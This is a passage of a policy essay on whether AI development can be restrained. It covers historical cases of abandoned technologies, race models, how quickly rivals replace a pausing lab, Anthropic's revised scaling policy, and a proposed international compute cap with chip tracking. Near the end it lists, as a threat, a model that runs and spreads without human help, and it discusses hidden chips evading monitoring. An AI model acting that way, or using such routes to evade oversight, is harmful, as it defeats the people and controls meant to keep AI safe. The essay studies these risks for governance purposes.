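| Biological weapons | A weapon of doubtful military use | The United States from 1969, then the countries that joined the 1972 convention | Over 50 years | No: the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
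| Outdoor trials of solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | Knowledge of whether it would work and what harm it would do | Universities and local authorities, usually after protests | Since about 2012 | Partly: a start-up has released small amounts of sulphur dioxide without waiting for agreement |

These cases differ greatly in how much people gave up by holding back. The biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 replaced their moratorium with safety rules that still prohibited some experiments. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and patients could get it a few years later, so the delay did little harm. But commercial pressure was already straining the rules by 1977, when a San Francisco team racing others to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

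At the other extreme, officials' caution delayed work on a vaccine against strep A, a common bacterium. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether a vaccine would have worked, but one that prevented a tenth of those deaths would have saved 50,000 people a year.

Nuclear power is the largest commercial case. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. If it had kept its share, reactors would produce very roughly 2,500 terawatt-hours more a year, worth $125 billion at $50 per megawatt-hour. But other power stations supplied that electricity, so customers hardly noticed. The main loss was in air quality and carbon emissions. These harms are externalities, which fall on people outside the transaction and aren't included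 in the price, so the people who chose restraint lost little by it. It is also unclear how much of the decline was due to restraint, since reactors often cost far more than planned and investors had reason to avoid them anyway.

Human germline editing is the hardest case for a determinist to explain. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. In 2018, He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison, although China could have treated him as a pioneer.

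Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take many decades to give a country any advantage and has been feasible for only about one human generation. Embryo editing would also be slow to bring an advantage, since the embryos would need at least twenty years to become scientists or soldiers. This is a fair reply, but it narrows their original claim that technologies appear soon after they become possible, so that it now covers only technologies that bring an advantage quickly.

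### When restraint failed

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty documents. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to the British, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

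The convention had no inspections, so the Soviet government could cheat at little risk. The United States had given up its own weapons, but the Soviet government didn't do the same. This is a serious reason to doubt that one country's restraint in AI will lead others to follow.

It is less clear that the episode supports Dafoe's mechanism. The Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from its biological weapons, and the United States, which had nuclear weapons, never had to restart its own programme to compete. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) lists advanced biological weapons, cloning and germline engineering among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. That overstates the restraint on biological weapons. Most countries did abstain, but the Soviet Union, one of the two most powerful, did not, and one country may be enough to do the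 harm if a technology is sufficiently dangerous.

Nuclear weapons raise the same problem. Maas reports that states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten states have built a bomb, which is between a quarter and a third of that number. This is a much better record than most people expected in the 1960s, and it shows that states can limit the spread of a technology. But they didn't prevent the bomb's invention, and the Soviet Union built its own only four years after the United States.

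### Why nobody can count the cases

Abandoned technologies leave less evidence behind than those that were built. Maas argued on Verfassungsblog that this leads people to underestimate how common restraint has been. They remember the arms races and failed treaties, but few have heard that Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and that it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological "death dust", and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, a national computer network that was an early kind of internet.

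Governments sometimes drop a weapon because of its risks, but later observers often assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. The records don't always support this. Maas found that treaty commitments, public pressure or fear of the risks seem to have been decisive in some cases, while in others the cause was cost, infighting or a belief that the technology was impossible.

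*No True Scotland* takes an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers near what is now Peshawar that may have stood 400 feet high or more, taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning eventually burned them down. Historians mostly study what survives, so they must also miss most plans that were never built.

So restraint is probably more common than it looks. But people can also overestimate it, because secret violations are hard to see too. Anyone who had drawn up the table above in 1985 might well have put "yes" next to biological weapons. A list compiled by looking for restraint will also include doubtful cases. Maas says that electric cars, which sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, declined because buyers saw petrol engines as more masculine and dreamed of touring. That may be so, but batteries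 were also heavy and ran out quickly. English investors reportedly avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, which is hardly a decision to hold back.

We can't say what share of valuable technologies people abandoned, because we have no count of everything they could have built. But one well-documented example of a useful technology that nobody built for fifty years is enough to refute the claim that this never happens, though not the claim that it rarely does.

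### Did any of them offer profits like AI's?

A determinist could accept every row of the table and still argue that none of those technologies promised profits close to AI's. The amounts do differ greatly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about six times as much in 2026 as nuclear power lost in yearly sales, by the rough calculation above. Concorde never earned back its development costs, and nobody has yet made much money from human cloning or solar geoengineering.

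The timing of the profits may matter even more than their size. Maas concedes that restraint came most easily when a technology took a long time to develop, with uncertain results and nothing to sell along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, is useless until it flies. Restraint was also easier when a single institution could end the work with one decision, or when the public disliked the idea. He thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI. Developers have something to sell at every stage, several companies are building it at once, and each can point to hundreds of millions of satisfied users.

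This is a strong reason to expect that restraint will be harder for AI than it was in any of the cases in the table. But it doesn't show that restraint is impossible, and neither do the examples that Barnett and colleagues offer. Britain used its industrial machines and only wanted to keep them from its competitors. The American government had strong encryption itself. Printing had already spread across Europe when kings tried to control it. In all three cases, somebody was trying to keep an existing, useful technology from other people, which is much harder than agreeing not to invent it, especially when the technology is software that anyone can copy. It's hard to find a case in which the leading powers jointly tried to prevent something as lucrative as AI. Nobody who could have stopped electricity or the computer seriously tried. History therefore gives us very little evidence about whether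 such an attempt would work.

Profit also depends on what people expect a technology to do. Grace argues that if a certain kind of AI would probably ruin its own creators, then no economic force pushes anyone to build it, any more than one pushes people to build a machine that spreads caviar on roads. People might still build it by mistake, but that is a different problem from greed. She acknowledges that the argument is weaker if the people in charge are wrong about the danger, or if the harm would fall mostly on others or come late enough that they don't mind. Still, it means that the incentive to build AI can change. Evidence of danger that convinced investors and customers would reduce it, as fear of accidents reduced the demand for reactors.

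Drago also objects to the determinists' reply because if a technology counts as decisively useful only once somebody has built it, no abandoned technology can be a counterexample. Avoiding this problem requires judging a technology's usefulness before it is built. AI easily meets that standard, given how much customers already pay for it. So the determinists' narrower claim, about technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages, does apply to AI, but the claim lacks a good record of past tests.

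Barnett and colleagues themselves say that restraint is feasible when a close substitute exists. Aguirre, who wants a hard limit on the computation that developers may use to train and run a model, claims that AI within that limit could provide nearly all the benefits that people really want. If so, AI would resemble nuclear power more than nuclear weapons, because people could give up the most dangerous kind and lose little. Whether he is right depends on how well limited systems can compete.

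### Steering the order and the form

Barnett and colleagues think that giving workers better tools can't increase output as much as automating their jobs. They compare giving a human cleaner better equipment with building a robot that does the whole job. Even with better equipment, every room still needs a person in it, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They believe the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

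Drago accepts that physics and incentives limit what people can build, and that a new invention often makes the next one obvious. But he disputes that these fix the order in which technologies are developed. Nothing about computers required methods of attacking them to come before methods of defending them. If people can foresee a technology's harms, they can develop the remedy early, or a version with fewer drawbacks.

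His main example is renewable energy. For a long time wind and solar power could not compete with coal. Governments subsidised them anyway because of climate change, engineers improved them, and prices fell until they could compete without subsidies. Drago says renewables now produce close to half of all electricity, but the global figure is about a third. Even that would have seemed fanciful in 1990. He also cites the Moon landing, which had no market demand. It happened because a government wanted it, and the programme gave the makers of integrated circuits some of their first large orders.

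A smaller example concerns the form an invention takes. Refrigerators can run on gas or electricity. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* credits the electric version's success to the power industry's influence over consumers rather than to any inherent superiority. Most people today don't know there was an alternative, which is another example of the selection effect.

The historian Alex Roland describes technology as an open door. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses this image to argue that people choose both whether to open the door, by inventing something, and whether to go through it. He adds that those who want to go through often pay others to open it. For AI, this means that investors and large customers have more influence over the form it takes than the stream-and-valley picture suggests. For example, a hospital has a small influence if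 it buys only systems that leave decisions to doctors.

Such steering may be harder for AI that assists people than it was for solar power. Solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, so solar only had to become cheaper. A tool that helps an accountant will always cost more to use than software that replaces the accountant, because somebody still has to pay the accountant. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but eventually the human stopped adding anything. Subsidies or laws could keep people involved for longer, as they kept solar power alive, but here they might have to continue indefinitely.

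Drago expects people who fear for their jobs to pay for tools that keep them competitive, just as the success of fast food created customers for weight-loss drugs. A very large number of people would want such tools, but the demand would last only as long as they earned enough to buy them. He worries that if automation gets too far ahead, tools for human workers could become too expensive to revive, as nuclear power did. The order of development therefore matters a great deal. Delaying full automation by ten years, even if it still arrived, would give the makers of these tools ten more years of paying customers.

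## If one developer holds back, will another take its place?

Delaying AI by ten years would take many companies acting together. A single company that thinks AI is moving too fast can only stop its own work. The usual objection to stopping is that a rival would soon build whatever the company gave up. We can now roughly estimate how replaceable a company's work is.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

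Suppose the leading company stops for a year and its closest rival, seven weeks behind, carries on as before. The frontier stands still for seven weeks until the rival catches up, then advances at the old pace. By the end of the year, the rival has moved the frontier forward by 45 weeks' progress instead of 52, so the leading company was about 87% replaceable.

That figure is for models, and a company's new model can overtake its own earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out seven weeks after its GPT-5.4 Pro, and both scored higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.7 points ahead of Gemini, and OpenAI's best score had risen by about 1.1 points a month since GPT-5. At that rate, Google was two to three months behind. But the margins of error are wider than the gap, so Google may not have been behind at all.

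If every company that keeps its models closed stopped at once, the developers of open-weight models would remain. Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag is six months if an open model has to score higher than the closed one, rather than just close enough that the difference could be chance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

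All these figures describe followers that have a leader to learn from. They can train on the outputs of the leader's models, hire its staff and skip approaches that failed. They also raise money more easily because the leader has shown that customers will pay. If the leaders stopped, the followers would reach the leaders' level within months and then have to find the next step themselves. Suppose that all the closed developers stopped for a year, and that the open ones caught up in four months but could then go only half as fast. At the end of the year, the frontier would be eight months behind where it would otherwise have been, compared with four months if the open developers had kept their earlier pace. Nobody knows whether half is the right figure, but some slowdown seems likely.

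Followers may also race because the leaders do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behave similarly, a leader that slows down gives its rivals less reason to cut corners. But a company that pauses and then returns from behind may take more risks than before. A laboratory game can suggest the direction of these effects but not their size.

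A company that shut down would also help its rivals, because they could take on its customers, engineers and rented chips. If Anthropic closed, Google and Amazon could sell the computing power it had reserved to somebody else. If the company had several close rivals, these gains could offset much of what they lose by having one fewer leader to copy, so a delay of a few weeks to a few months is a reasonable guess. If all the leading companies halted, four months would probably be too low an estimate of the delay, because the remaining developers would lose most of what they copy and could not easily get the chips.

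These estimates are also based on released models, so a company with a much better model in-house would be harder to replace than its public score suggests. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competing AI firms, assumes that rivals see a firm's capabilities only some time after it has developed them. Leads may also be growing again. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, reports that the top score jumped in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174.

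Grace complains that people who discuss AI tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Seven weeks is a real delay, but a company that gave up its business to achieve it would be sacrificing a great deal.

### A model of the race

A company's choice to stay in or drop out affects the timing of AI development, and it may also affect how careful other companies are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how the effect on caution might arise.

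Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

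A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, not even their own, the calculation is short. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n when there are n teams, so the cost is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

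s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. A higher μ means more safety, since skill then matters more than cutting corners.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e (again, up to 1), because the runner-up would then have to take so much risk to win that it isn't worth trying.

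The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas with μ = 2, so the difference in skill between the best and worst possible teams counts twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
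| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, teams take fewer precautions when they know more. A team with no information chooses a moderate level of safety, but a leader that can see a rival close behind drops most of its precautions. The second case uncomfortably resembles the industry in 2026, when companies publish test results with each release and the leads are small.

Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it lowers the risk slightly if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. It falls because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

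In this model, a company that drops out can reduce the danger even though somebody else is certain to build the AI. With enmity at 1 and no information, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Only a handful of companies can afford to compete at the frontier, so losing one of them would matter more than losing one of the 72 programmes.

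It is unclear how far the model applies to real companies. Its teams are equally hostile and value safety equally, so it can't be used to predict what happens when the most careful one leaves. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* every firm's research adds to a common danger. The teams also can't drop out. With two teams, μ and e both at 0.5, and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.375. If one team credibly withdrew, the other could take every precaution, and the team that withdrew would get 1 − e, or 0.5. Each would therefore rather drop out than race, provided the other believed it and responded by taking more care. OpenAI made a promise of this sort in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general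 intelligence first, and would help it instead.

### When restraint pays

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Whether that is right depends on the payoffs. Suppose two companies each choose to race or hold back. The table shows one company's payoffs.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
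| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other company holds back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, or when p is above 2/3. A company should therefore hold back if it is fairly sure its rival will too, and race if it has serious doubts. If both hold back or both race, neither has a reason to change.

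If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the expected payoff from racing is 3p + 2. That is more than the 4p from restraint, however likely the other company is to restrain itself. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer helps, because a company that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race to get 5 instead of 4.

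The two versions differ only in how good it is to win alone, which depends on how dangerous the AI is. If winning is worth 5 when the company keeps control of its AI and nothing when it doesn't, a 40% chance of losing control lowers the expected value of winning to 3. Any chance above 20% lowers it below 4, and joint restraint can then hold if the companies trust each other enough.

Grace's core objection to the arms-race picture is that a side may have reason to build only if the other side does. In her ordinary arms race, each side loses 1 by building weapons, and a side that builds alone takes the other's possessions, worth 10. Each side therefore does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything. Building alone now has an expected payoff of −1, so neither side wants to start. But if the other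 side builds, a side loses 6 on average by joining in and 10 by abstaining, so each side should do whatever the other does.

With Grace's numbers, the game is an ordinary arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and nobody should build if it is above 90%. In between, each side should copy the other. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up and that human extinction is far worse than losing ten units. If destruction were 17 times as bad as losing to the rival, a 5% chance of it would make building alone a mistake.

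Grace has shown that AI need not be a prisoner's dilemma, but not that the companies agree with her. An executive who thinks that only other companies' models are dangerous will still race. A country's estimate of p also depends heavily on whether it can check what the other country is doing.

Speeding up may be the wrong response even to a rival who is certain to race. Grace also built a spreadsheet in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the value of its safety work reaches the other player. In one of her examples, AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom if nobody works on safety, and the rival puts everything into speed. The other player is still better off putting everything into safety, because making the likely winner's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning. She warns that the answer changes easily with the assumptions. It depends most on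 whether the rival uses the safety research.

### Does it matter who does it?

A company that can't change whether AI gets built may conclude that it does nothing wrong by building it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He describes a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but correctly points out that someone else will take the job if he doesn't.

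Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he can't simply say that weapons work is wrong. He also rejects the familiar reply, "What if everyone did that?" If the scientist describes his situation fully, including that a qualified replacement is waiting, asking what would happen if everyone in that situation took the job gives the same answer as judging his own choice by its consequences.

Glover is much less patient with people who say their contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes just one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference*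 (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, contrasts this with an election, where votes beyond the winning one change nothing.

Whether anyone builds powerful AI is more like the election, because one successful company is enough. Competitive pressure is more like the beans, because each company that joins gives the others a little more reason to hurry, and none can excuse itself by saying its own part is small. A developer might therefore be right that others would build powerful AI without it, and still share the blame for how recklessly the industry builds it.

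Glover's main answer is that the weapons scientist has probably overlooked some side effects of his choice. If he turns down the job, he could do something useful instead, which his replacement may not have planned to do. Refusing on principle may also influence his colleagues a little, whereas the candidates he would have beaten would just have complained about the job market. He could also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job intending to work slowly, years of pretending might damage his honesty in the rest of his life.

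Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family to support and no other offers might be justified in taking the job. He also criticises people who refuse only to stay morally pure while others suffer the consequences. Even so, he notes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less", though the person who acts may never see this effect.

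### Founding or joining a careful company

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is the obvious test case. Its founders have long defended the company as a bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This goes further than the scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, because the founders also claim that their presence improves the outcome.

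Their claim is plausible for several reasons. A careful company can test its models more thoroughly than the company that would otherwise have led, study dangers that appear only in the most capable systems, and publish methods that its rivals adopt. Governments are also more likely to listen to people who build the technology. The same reasoning applies to individuals. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) discusses how to compare careers when somebody else would fill the post. The difference between you and your replacement is then what counts. An engineer who makes training faster at a company with plenty of good applicants may change very little, but someone who insists on delaying a dangerous release may change a lot.

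But founding a company, unlike taking an existing job, adds a team to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at 1, μ = 2 and no information, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60% if it behaves like the rest. If it insists on complete safety while the other four keep to the safety level the model predicts for a five-team race, it wins only about 3% of the time, compared with 20% if it matched them. A company that wants to be both careful and first must be much more skilled than its rivals, or compromise.

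Short leads create the same difficulty, because a company that is seven weeks ahead can spend at most seven weeks on extra precautions before a competitor overtakes it. If other companies would have built the same technology anyway, joining the race does less harm, but a careful company can also do less good by leading it. Most of that good has to come from what other companies copy from the leader and from laws it helps to pass.

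Glover's side effects also apply here. A safety-minded company makes frontier AI a respectable career for people who might otherwise have refused to work on it. The company also finds it harder to campaign for restraint. When Amodei called for pacing, some people dismissed it as marketing. Its staff hold shares that are worth more if the company keeps up with its competitors, which can bias even honest employees towards arguments for keeping up.

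The case for joining an existing company to work on safety therefore seems stronger than the case for founding another one. Someone who joins doesn't add a competitor, and can leave and speak out if the safety work turns out to be for show. Whether Anthropic's founding did more good than harm is much harder to judge, because nobody can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done without it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

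In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training more capable models if they outpaced its safety procedures, even if other developers continued. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and does not include this commitment. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It now promises to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, some of them with outside review.

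Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was that other developers could take its place. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic had also hoped that the industry would come to agree about the risks, but this hadn't happened. Firstpost reports that Anthropic complained that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, with little progress on safety at the US federal level. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

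Critics objected to the loss of a firm limit. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now release a model whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He credited the company with honesty, because he thought openly abandoning a promise was better than quietly breaking it later. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was also negative at first. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* warns that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. GovAI became more favourable after a closer look, mainly because the new reports should make Anthropic more transparent, though the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

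Anthropic's argument is reasonable about timing. A pause by one company would probably have delayed the frontier by weeks or months, and Anthropic would have lost customers and influence. But a promise to pause can matter even if no one has to keep it. Within eight months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks. If companies copy each other's commitments, they can also copy their withdrawal, and researchers at GovAI fear that others will use the new policy as an excuse. Glover called such effects spirals, as when a small party loses votes, looks less likely to win, and so loses more. In the same way, one company dropping a safety promise makes it easier for the next to do so.

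Anthropic could have kept a conditional promise to pause if its main competitors did. In the two-company game, such a promise does Anthropic no harm if the others race, and it makes restraint more attractive to a rival that would rather not race. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators. If each company would slow down provided the other did too, their problem is closer to the first version of the game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and a regulator could solve it by giving each good reason to trust that the other will hold back.

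## Could governments stop or slow AI development?

A regulator could give American companies good reason to trust each other, but it would have no power over companies in China. This is one reason Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that governments could not stop AI or even slow it much. He called the idea of doing so "fundamentally untenable". Researchers who want a halt have described in some detail how governments might enforce one and how they could lose the chance.

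### Amodei's case against a halt

Amodei thinks powerful AI is too easy to make for anyone to prevent it. He writes that such systems almost emerge by themselves from the right data and enough computing power, and that their creation was probably inevitable once humanity invented the transistor. If one company held back, others would build them nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He can't see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, because AI has so much economic and military value and there is so little means of enforcing a deal.

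Amodei adds that even mild rules fail to pass because so much money is at stake. Anthropic had campaigned for chip export controls and modest regulation, and American policymakers had largely rejected both. He calls this a trap, because the prize is so large that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain AI at all.

A simple recipe for AI doesn't help developers who can't get enough computing power. Aguirre estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training run had grown 100-million-fold in ten years. If better AI depends this heavily on something physical and expensive, governments have something to control. The invention of the transistor might explain why somebody will eventually build powerful AI, but it happened almost 80 years ago, so it doesn't show whether governments could delay powerful AI for another ten or twenty years.

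The argument about authoritarian countries is stronger, but it concerns a halt by the democracies alone. China might well keep going if America stopped alone, but it might stop too if America offered a deal under which both stopped and each could check on the other. As in Grace's two-player example, a side that fears the technology may want to build it only if the other side does. Amodei's case therefore depends mostly on his claim that nobody could enforce such a deal.

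He allows one exception. Democracies could slow authoritarian countries down by refusing to sell them advanced chips and the machines for making them. He thinks the resulting lead would last a few years at most, because those countries would learn to make their own chips. Democracies could use some of this lead to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead, while laws and industry standards kept their own companies from racing each other. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, valued the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, and this plan is its main remedy for the race between countries.

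The American government has not applied it consistently. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites reports that in May 2026 it cleared ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Two months earlier, a co-founder of an American technology company had faced charges of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia's AI chips to China. (Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which favours a halt. He is not the determinist Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

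The exception also weakens Amodei's main argument. If the democracies can slow China for years without its consent by controlling chips, they already have part of what they would need to enforce a deal with it.

### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the paper, examines in a later one what could make the agreement unworkable.

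The central rule would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller ones freely. This cap is well below what developers already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the cap allows, and GPT-4 took about 20 times as much in 2022, by an Epoch AI estimate that Aguirre cites. People could keep using existing models.

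To enforce the cap, governments would gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can visit. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their top speed, would need about four years to do 10²⁴ calculations. A small business could therefore own a few without being able to train a banned model in any useful time. Governments would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

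The agreement would also restrict research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could track it through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Finally, the countries would inspect each other. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in them to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

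A halt by a few countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If America and China both paused but did nothing to stop other countries, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect America and China to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI, and by sanctioning those that refuse. Barnett accepts that in extreme cases enforcement might require military force.

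The halt could go on for decades, until researchers had a long record of success in making AI do what people intend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, America would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments would gain powers over computers and researchers that they might abuse. They respond to the last point by arguing that without an agreement, one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which they consider a far greater danger to freedom. This won't persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is a real prospect, because they will see a lot of new surveillance for very little benefit.

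*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out that existing laws already use one part of the scheme, compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. But a duty to test and report is much easier to accept and enforce than a ban.

### Why concentrated chip-making helps

Unlike encryption software, an advanced chip factory is very hard to copy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore track nearly every new AI chip, and in the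 worst case governments could stop production there.

Chips already in use are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million (22%) untraced. Many owners of the untraced chips would declare them once their governments joined an agreement, but each government would suspect the others of hiding some. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of any such agreement to fail. They also find that existing proposals focus on monitoring chips that governments already know about.

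The concentration of chip suppliers won't last forever, because China is building its own chip industry. A deal would be much easier to enforce while everyone still depends on the same few suppliers. Another weakness is that TSMC has most of its advanced factories in Taiwan, which China claims. Barnett warns that a war between America and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible, and it could make both sides more eager for any AI that might give them a military advantage.

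### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments that came to see AI as too dangerous could still restrain it. He describes 15 developments that could prevent this, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments can't find existing chips; they can't track new ones | People find ways around the monitoring, or governments stop trusting it |
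| The training threshold | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need less computing power, or gain ability from running for longer | Developers learn to train across many separate sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; one runs and spreads without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI and the public wants more; world power shifts, or America and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; countries refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish violations |

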